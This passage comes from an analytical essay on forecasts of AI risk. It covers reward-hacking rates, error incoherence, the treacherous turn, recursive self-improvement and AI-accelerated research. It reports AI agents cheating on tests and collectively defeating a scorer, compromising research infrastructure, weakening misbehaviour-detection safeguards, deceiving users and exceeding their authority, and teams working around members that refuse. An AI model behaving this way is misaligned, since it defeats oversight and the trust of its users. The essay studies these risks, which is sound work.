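| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All the models learned from human text and then from rewards, so this general training method can't by itself determine how much a model cheats. The variation is consistent with Omohundro's theory, since developers may have counteracted the tendency in some models. The low rates should surprise anyone who expected every capable system to cheat whenever it could.

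The table is weaker evidence of what the models' goals are. A model might have a low rate because it aims to do what the user intended, or because training has taught it to recognise when cheating would be caught. A high rate could come from a general aim of scoring well, or from a collection of bad habits learned on particular training tasks. The rates are also hard to measure. The usual methods rely on human inspectors or AI judges, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both can be unreliable. Its alternative is to plant loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

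Experiments with groups of agents come closer to distinguishing between these explanations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A calculating reward-seeker might do the same, since the example shows that cheating works. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which makes little sense if the goal is to get work accepted. Imitation explains this better, and it is a plausible habit for a model trained on human text.

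Imitated cheating can still be dangerous. In Vaid's experiments it carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In Anthropic research from August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Narrow rewards can apparently produce a general disposition, even if nobody specified it as an objective.

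### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a hot mess

A paperclip maximizer fails in the same direction every time. If language models instead fail in a different way on each attempt, the single-goal picture describes them badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

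Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and approaches 1 when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts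 at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

Greater ability did not reliably make models more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall and were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their remaining errors were, if anything, less consistent. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each step of an optimizer searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

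Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways a neural network can behave amount to maximizing anything, so developers would have to work hard to produce a true optimizer even if they were trying to.

The study is good evidence against treating the models it tested as paperclip maximizers. It can't show what happens when developers reward the wrong thing, because its tasks had clear right answers and, Hägele and colleagues judged, no serious mismatch between the training goal and the intended one. They worry that where there is a mismatch, bias will come to dominate as models improve. The paperclip story describes such a mismatch, and Gray Swan's tests are closer to that case.

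The measure also can't distinguish an accident from an occasional deliberate act. If a model passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p, so the incoherence is p. An agent that cheats in 8% of its attempts at a task, and plans the cheating carefully each time, would therefore have an incoherence of 92%, and its cheating would look like noise. High bias doesn't imply a goal either, since a model that has learned a false date will repeat it every time.

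Agents can also be more persistent together than these tests of single models suggest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents that kept up a shared effort over several days to defeat a test's automated scorer. Incoherence tends to build up over a long task when nothing corrects it, but agents may correct it by checking one another's work. Similarly, in a simpler setting, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. They doubt that averaging will help much with actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

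The evidence on convergent subgoals is mixed too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. But an agent that protected its final goal would not drop it over a user's passing remark, and OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer the work as a new goal and lost track of the original request.

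### The treacherous turn

Bostrom foresaw that an AI's good behaviour might reassure people. In his 2012 paper, an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi cooperates with people while this gets it more digits, and stops cooperating as soon as it expects to get more by destroying humanity. His book *Superintelligence* calls this the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly well as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

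The AI need not have been lying from the start. Bostrom also imagines one whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the only way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before that point, an honest answer about its plans would have revealed nothing alarming.

Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows why good behaviour is weak evidence against a treacherous turn. After a model passes a test, the odds that it is a patient deceiver become

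prior odds × P(pass | deceiver) / P(pass | honest)

A deceiver that recognises tests will pass them as reliably as an honest model, so even a thousand passes don't change the odds that a model is deceptive. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went 48% of the time beyond the target it had permission to attack, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may respect limits better, or it may have improved in the way Bostrom's theory predicts, by getting better at noticing what the test is for.

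The best reply is that the evidence counts fairly strongly against a hidden strategy in current models. A system biding its time would have every reason to behave well in small matters, yet models have cheated at chess and deleted other teams' files where anyone could find out. Models also do much of their planning in writing. When testers asked Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found its written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require, and a long-term plot would be a complex task.

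This evidence counts for much less against a single-goal optimizer in later models, which may plan with fewer written steps. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects future systems of a different design to be far more ruthless than language models. But it would be unfair to treat cheating as proof that a model has bad goals and also treat the absence of cheating as proof that it is hiding them. If no behaviour can count against the theory, behaviour can't support it either, and the evidence will have to come from how models reach their decisions.

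An AI with goals of its own might also have no reason to attack people. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects such systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade, because people and AIs can both gain from specialising. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions in his 2012 paper concern an agent with no serious rivals, and he also allows that an agent competing with others of similar power may gain nothing by trying to seize more resources. The danger from a single wrong goal therefore depends heavily on whether one AI could get far enough ahead of everyone else to stop needing their cooperation.

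## The forecast of one agent that improves itself

One way for an AI to get that far ahead is to become good at making AI. I. J. Good set out the classic argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

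Good also guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess for 1965. His argument is less useful for the years before the intelligence explosion, because it starts from a machine that beats people at everything. Machines in 2026 beat people at some parts of AI research and need a lot of help with others.

Yudkowsky turned the argument into a plan to build a "seed AI", his term for a program that starts with modest abilities but understands its own source code well enough to rewrite it. Each rewrite makes it a better programmer, able to find improvements that the previous version would have missed. This is a pure form of recursive self-improvement. In 2006 his organisation, then called the Singularity Institute and later MIRI, was openly asking for money to build such a system. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he jokingly called the organisation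 the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion".

### What a sudden jump requires

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued from 2008 to 2013, mainly about whether a single program, "a brain in a box in a basement", could make very rapid progress alone. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI's ability would shoot up over weeks or hours until it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster than it does now, but he thought that AIs, their owners and the businesses around them would all improve together.

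A program in a basement can overtake the world only if it needs little from outside. Yudkowsky thought that about ten deep insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, separated the programs of the time from superhuman AI. If so, a program that found the next insight might improve enormously overnight.

He also thought the AI would need little hardware. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. An AI that needs much more computing power has to rent, steal or build it, which takes time and may attract attention. And he expected the AI's improvements to stay local, because rivals with different designs couldn't use them. Otherwise, they could copy each advance and keep up.

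### How these assumptions have held up

The 2023 review of the debate, which supplied the scoring rule based on surprise, judged these three assumptions along with the ones about emulations and human knowledge. It criticized Yudkowsky most for his view of hardware. He had argued that a mind's quality matters more than its size or speed. He thought we could learn very little from the human brain being four times bigger than a chimpanzee's, since most of the difference between the species was probably in the algorithms. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

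The reviewer's main example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people usually treat as the start of modern AI's rise. Graphics chips let its makers train a much bigger network than before in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power developers used in training runs doubled roughly every six months. Suppose that in 2008 a follower of Yudkowsky gave a 10% chance that training the first broadly capable AI would take enormous computers, and a follower of Hanson gave 60%. The outcome would then surprise the first by 3.3 bits and the second by 0.7 bits.

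Some commenters on the review thought this understated the importance of algorithms. One thought that if recent research papers had been sent back to 2008 without the chips, people would have made rapid progress with the machines they had, and would have built bigger ones once they knew what to run on them. Another pointed out that a model needs far less hardware to run than to train, and that some models run on a laptop. The reviewer replied that those models were much worse than the best ones, and that a mind that can't learn anything lasting is not what Yudkowsky had described.

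Yudkowsky thinks AI has needed so much computing power because researchers aren't clever enough to do without it. He could be right. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which means far more efficient ways of learning must exist, and a superhuman researcher might find them. But he also forecast what would happen first, and Hanson's forecast of that was much more accurate.

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to differ so much in design that they couldn't easily share knowledge or better code. He thought that even two AIs of the same design would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and that their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge. Early cars, for instance, ran on steam as well as petrol.

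The reviewer judged that Hanson was clearly right on this point. Nearly all the leading systems are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and improvements to transformers help with speech, images and text. People can even merge two variants of a model by averaging their weights.

Several commenters disagreed about the merging. Averaging works well only when two models share a starting point and much of their early training. If two separately trained models have each learned a different fact, there is no easy way to make a third that contains both. One commenter thought that developers mostly throw old models away and train new ones, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would have expected. Another suggested that nobody bothers to combine language models because they were all trained on much the same text.

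Learned knowledge does seem harder to transfer than methods, but methods matter more for whether one project can get far ahead of the rest. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would be useful to its rivals. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy can therefore keep improvements local for a while, though this is not the reason Yudkowsky gave. Such secrets are hard to keep when researchers can change jobs.

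Forecasts of how many insights AI would need are harder to score. Hanson expected a few big ideas and a great many small ones, and thought most tools needed thousands of small insights from a large community before they worked well. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson's view, citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter answered that the transformer is a very simple idea and that the main difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to be more computing power and the engineering to use it.

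Nobody has defined what counts as one insight, which is part of the trouble. Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate for simple designs with broad abilities, since people design cars with a brain that has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". This would count in his favour, but the reviewer searched the 700 pages and couldn't find the claim. In any case, a basement foom needs insights that one program can turn into ability within weeks. Getting from the transformer research paper to ChatGPT took five years, a lot of engineering and much larger computers.

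Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better. One commenter who had reread the debate thought Yudkowsky had done better, except in dismissing big, simple networks. Another thought it reasonable to postpone most verdicts, since Hanson believed advanced AI was still fairly far off and Yudkowsky expected a lot to change by the time of the intelligence explosion. AI has since begun to do a growing share of AI research.

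### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in detail how the company was using AI to develop AI that September. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

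OpenAI measures its agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026 its agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as long. OpenAI published a second set of figures in November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describe further growth.

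| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily AI use, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily AI use, researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar amounts use list prices and rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, so the median researcher didn't necessarily get four times as much work from the agents in October. Running time is a poor measure of output too, because an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a workday to the total.

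Success rates are more informative. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Its September figures show that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

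Success rates varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. This may be because faults in a training run often show up in its measurements, while code that runs a finished model has to be both correct and very fast on unusual hardware.

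Agents have also taken over much of the technical support. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This could understate their contribution to planning, since a decision to drop a line of research can fit into one sentence, but the researchers' own accounts also suggest that agents contribute little to it. In interviews, they complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

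The researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The estimate depends partly on ratings by Claude itself.

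### Why this is not a program rewriting itself

A seed AI would edit its own code, run the new version and start again, perhaps many times a day. At OpenAI, researchers decide what to try. Agents write the code for an experiment, start it, watch for faults and help analyse the results, and people correct them along the way. The teams then combine the changes that worked and train a new model, which can take months. If the new model passes its tests, researchers start using it and the process repeats.

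The agents can't improve themselves directly in this process. A language model's abilities lie in billions of weights, which no person or model can rewrite as a programmer rewrites code. Agents instead work on the training methods, the data and the tests, and any benefit goes to a later model. The exception is the harness, which an agent can change in minutes. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score at unfamiliar games by changing two settings, with no new training.

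People can also interrupt the process. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used to train models, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it further restricted work on that model. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models and offset about 85% of the drop, so limiting one model evidently does little to slow research as a whole.

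Humans don't fully control the loop either. In an October incident report mentioned by EconoTimes, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for detecting bad behaviour by AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist had already called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

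Someone sympathetic to Yudkowsky could count all of a company's agents as one system, since they may all be copies of the same model. This would make sense if the copies worked together towards an aim of their own, and METR has seen hundreds of agents cooperate for days to defeat a scorer. But the description fits ordinary research poorly, because different people give the agents separate jobs.

### Weak skills hold back strong ones

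Suppose that AI makes a share f of research work s times faster and has no effect on the rest. The whole then goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is a share of the time that the work took before. Parallel copies are subject to the same arithmetic when part of a job has to happen in sequence. With f = 0.8 and s = 10, a job that used to take 100 hours takes 20 hours for the part that AI can't help with and 8 for the rest. That is 28 hours, or 3.6 times faster. The unaided part has gone from a fifth of the work to 71% of it, which is why OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

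| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If an AI is already good at 80% of the work, becoming ten times faster at that part barely changes the total time. But if the AI is very fast, going from 95% to 100% makes an enormous difference. An uneven profile therefore delays an intelligence explosion, but it could also make the last stage rather sudden, because the strong skills can't have their full effect until the remaining weaknesses are gone. A smooth extrapolation from the early speed-up could badly underestimate that last stage.

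It is tempting to put OpenAI's 46% into the formula as f, but this would be a mistake. The figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, and leaves out everything they kept for themselves. It also isn't a share of time saved. Suppose that a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to describe and 30 minutes to check, and that the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails. With a success rate p, the expected time in hours is

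0.75 + 3(1 − p)

At a 46% success rate, the expected time is 2.4 hours, so the researcher finishes such tasks 1.3 times faster. At 79%, the rate for watching training runs, the researcher is 2.2 times faster. At 25%, the rate for serving code, the expected time is exactly three hours, so the agent saves no time. Researchers probably save more time than this, because they can do something else while the agent works and can often use part of a failed attempt. They may also save less if a mistake is hard to spot.

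The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they write more code when it takes less effort. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Some of this code is wordier than what people would write, and some does things that nobody would have bothered with before. If code and everything else contribute equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product, eight times the code alone gives 2.8 times the output. If half the code they now write is padding, output only doubles.

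### How much faster AI is improving

METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It examined test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

Its main measure was Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. By this measure, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

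The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also had no similar company without AI to compare with Anthropic. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which language models do best, so the acceleration may be smaller for the kind of judgement that Epoch's staff found lacking. The estimated speed-up is still larger than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that a single jump could still explain the trend in public models, but not once the unreleased ones are included.

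Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the rate of AI progress has doubled, researchers must have become more than twice as productive. An AI system's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and researchers improve only the methods. Suppose compute keeps growing at its old rate. If compute and methods used to contribute equally to progress, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

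Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required help keeps growing. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would need to work roughly ten times faster, as if they had ten days for every day outside. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

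Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The speed-up formula implies that work can go ten times faster only if AI helps with at least 90% of it, however fast the AI is. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August, though it could help a great deal with work it didn't lead.

OpenAI's survey of 101 people suggests a gain even further below tenfold. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If a team of 60 with agents is worth about as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person worth about 1.7 people. The question was hypothetical, and the two companies may differ.

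People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Agents are far better now, so the error may not be in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that the true gain is well below tenfold and that some of Cotra's assumptions are wrong. For example, AI might help researchers choose better experiments, in which case they would need less extra labour for the same progress.

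### When improvement would speed up further

A large speed-up becomes an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which depends on the returns to research effort. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom causes some number of others to split. If that number averages slightly below one, the reaction dies out, and if it averages slightly above one, the reaction grows exponentially.

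A simple model shows where the threshold might lie for AI. Suppose AI does all the research, and whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, it can do twice as much research per month. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes w times as much work as the one before, and therefore w/2 times as long.

If w is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so the model must break down before then, when the software approaches some physical limit. If w is 3, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

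The model leaves out experiments, which need chips. If labour and chips matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and the number of chips stays fixed, twice the labour gives only 1.4 times the research. With w at 1.5, the second doubling then takes nearly 13 months instead of 9, so a shortage of chips alone can turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown. But more efficient software might also let each experiment run on fewer chips, which would move the threshold back up. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about hardware therefore still matters here, although Yudkowsky has been wrong about it so far.

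Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of w. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But the simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't do at present. For example, Epoch found that AI is still far behind people at inventing training methods. As long as people supply most of the judgement, improvements in AI add less than proportionally to research, and w would have to be lower for progress to keep accelerating.

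So far the speed has been somewhere between ordinary technological change and a foom. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff (the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence) fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In a May 2026 interview, he spoke of a gradual, medium-speed takeoff. If METR is right, the pace of improvement at one company roughly doubled over a year or so, which is much closer to that description than to a jump within weeks.

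A gradual takeoff could still leave one project far ahead. Suppose two companies follow the model with w at 1.5, and one is three months behind the other. At first, three months is a quarter of a doubling, about the gap between leading AI companies today. After five doublings, each new one takes less than three months, so the same delay puts the second company more than one doubling behind, and the gap keeps growing. The second company could catch up by copying the leader's methods, as Hanson expected, but the leader would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

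## The forecast of many AI services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI systems to take over more and more of the separate tasks that make up AI research, so that the technology as a whole would improve ever faster without any system rewriting its own code. He called the outcome comprehensive AI services. A service is anything an AI system does for somebody in limited time and with limited resources, such as translating a book or driving a car. The services would be generally intelligent as a collection, because one of them would be developing new services.

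In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained why he thought so many people had pictured a single agent instead. When they began writing, they had no advanced AI to study, so they modeled it on a simplified human being who rationally pursued a goal. By 2018 they could look at real systems, which came out of research laboratories and did particular jobs.

He also thought that the usual definitions of superintelligence confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn could still solve them. In machine learning, learning and competence are already separate, since developers first train a system and then run the finished product.

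One of Drexler's examples was a translation program that knows a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, because a good translator needs them. It translates one text after another, and Drexler didn't count it as an agent, however much it knew. He expected some services to be agents, such as self-driving cars, but these would be products with limited jobs.

Drexler expected AI to be easier to control as many services than as one agent. Services could compete and check one another, and developers could restrict the information and resources each one had. A model that predicted what people approve of could advise any system that planned actions. Human leaders would keep the important decisions because they wouldn't want to give them up. But Drexler also warned that services could help bad actors and help someone build a dangerous agent.

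### Drexler's verdict on his own forecast

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed it section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's view in 2023 |
|---|---|
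| AI speeds up AI research without rewriting itself | Fits: developers were using language models to produce training data |
| Learning and competence are separate | Fits: models learn a great deal without acting at all |
| Machines can learn to predict what people approve of | Has happened |
| Specialised systems supply specialised services | One general model supplies translation, conversation, programming and medical answers, though developers still adapt it to particular jobs |
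| A general agent is more complex than a set of services | Much weaker, because one model can hold many abilities |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Services make them less valuable, but they look easier to build than he had thought, and people will probably build them |

He had argued that a highly intelligent system need not have dangerous goals. This is still true, but he found it worrying that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play an AI bent on conquest, and that a prompt may be enough to make it do so.

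Drexler was assessing his own forecasts, and his 2018 talk contains a worse error than any in the table. Someone asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than separate ones. Drexler replied that he couldn't see what single objective would teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He said of learning everything from one objective, "I don't think that's a coherent idea." Predicting the next piece of text turned out to be such an objective, at least for the chemistry and the Greek. He was talking about reinforcement learning, which makes the mistake more understandable, but he used the argument to explain why general ability would come from many separate tasks.

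### One general model, adapted many times

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Drexler had overlooked the most important development, general models that developers can cheaply adapt to almost any task. Drexler's report had given him the impression that companies would train a new system from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest to automate. Training separate systems might make sense when training costs little, as it mostly did in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when training is expensive.

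Barnett illustrated the point with invented prices. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a company can build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, n tasks then cost

1,000n from scratch, or 999 + n with a shared model

The first task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion if each starts from scratch and about $1 trillion with the shared model. Barnett concluded that automation could go quickly from almost nothing to almost everything. Only a few companies would be able to afford the general model, and its flaws might appear in every service built on it. He still expected some specialisation, because a large model is expensive to run and a smaller one may be good enough for translation.

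Barnett saw all this as an update to Drexler's model, and he credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought Drexler deserved no such credit, because everyone, including Yudkowsky, had expected AIs to copy themselves. Kokotajlo pointed out that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values, and that an upgrade applied to all of them. Drexler had described a modular world of many different services, but the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models.

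Barnett replied that a copy's values depend partly on its instructions, and that the copies of GPT-4 did not plan together. He added that human assistants are generalists too, yet people still divide up their work. Neither man had much evidence about how copies behave in groups, because copies seldom worked in groups in 2023, though they often did by 2026.

### Personal agents for sale

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Muse can send an email or book travel, and take on long-term goals such as a year's exercise plan or a new business. It makes a plan with the user and then keeps working on its own, filling in forms and negotiating when necessary.

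OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, later that month. They first required a $100 monthly subscription, but in December OpenAI extended them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and look for ways to help without being asked. For example, a Dot might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check whether the shop matches prices, and start a refund request once the owner approves.

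People clearly want general agents, although Drexler's phrase "no compelling value" suggests they wouldn't. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026), though having an account doesn't mean they rely on the agent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026), but he has a commercial interest in promoting it.

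Drexler could reasonably answer that these products are services. In his 2018 talk he imagined a service that learns what its user wants, carries out plans in the world, and offers the user a choice before doing anything with a large impact. The Dot with the television refund fits this description closely. An agent that sets up and runs a business fits it less well, because the job has no obvious end and involves all kinds of decisions.

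Dots also confirm a prediction Drexler added in 2023 that the best general-purpose systems would use several models. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI began sending different tasks to different models in November because running everything on GPT-6 Astra took too much computing power. One of the alternatives, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much on the harder everyday tasks. But these are all general models from the same company and differ mainly in price, whereas Drexler had expected systems that differed in what they could do.

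### Whether a team is safer than one agent

Teams of agents have become a standard way to do large jobs. Anthropic used about 950 agents for its DNA search, and *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that many agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Some teams give each agent a narrow role, as in Drexler's model, so experiments can test whether dividing the work makes AI safer.

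*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on the same 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies. In one, the client was a bank that wanted higher profits from lending, and the real case involved a bank that had discriminated against borrowers. The teams' proposals did more for the client's business but were less ethical. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale.

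Part of the gap came from refusals. When a single agent refused, the job stopped, but when some members of a team refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.3 points. Drexler had hoped that several systems would check one another, but one system's refusal does little to check the others if they can work around it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model. The manager divided up the work, and in the basic version the programmers couldn't message one another. In one task they wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch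 at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

No program could do both. If it treats k of the 100 test patients, the average cost in dollars is

500 + 35k

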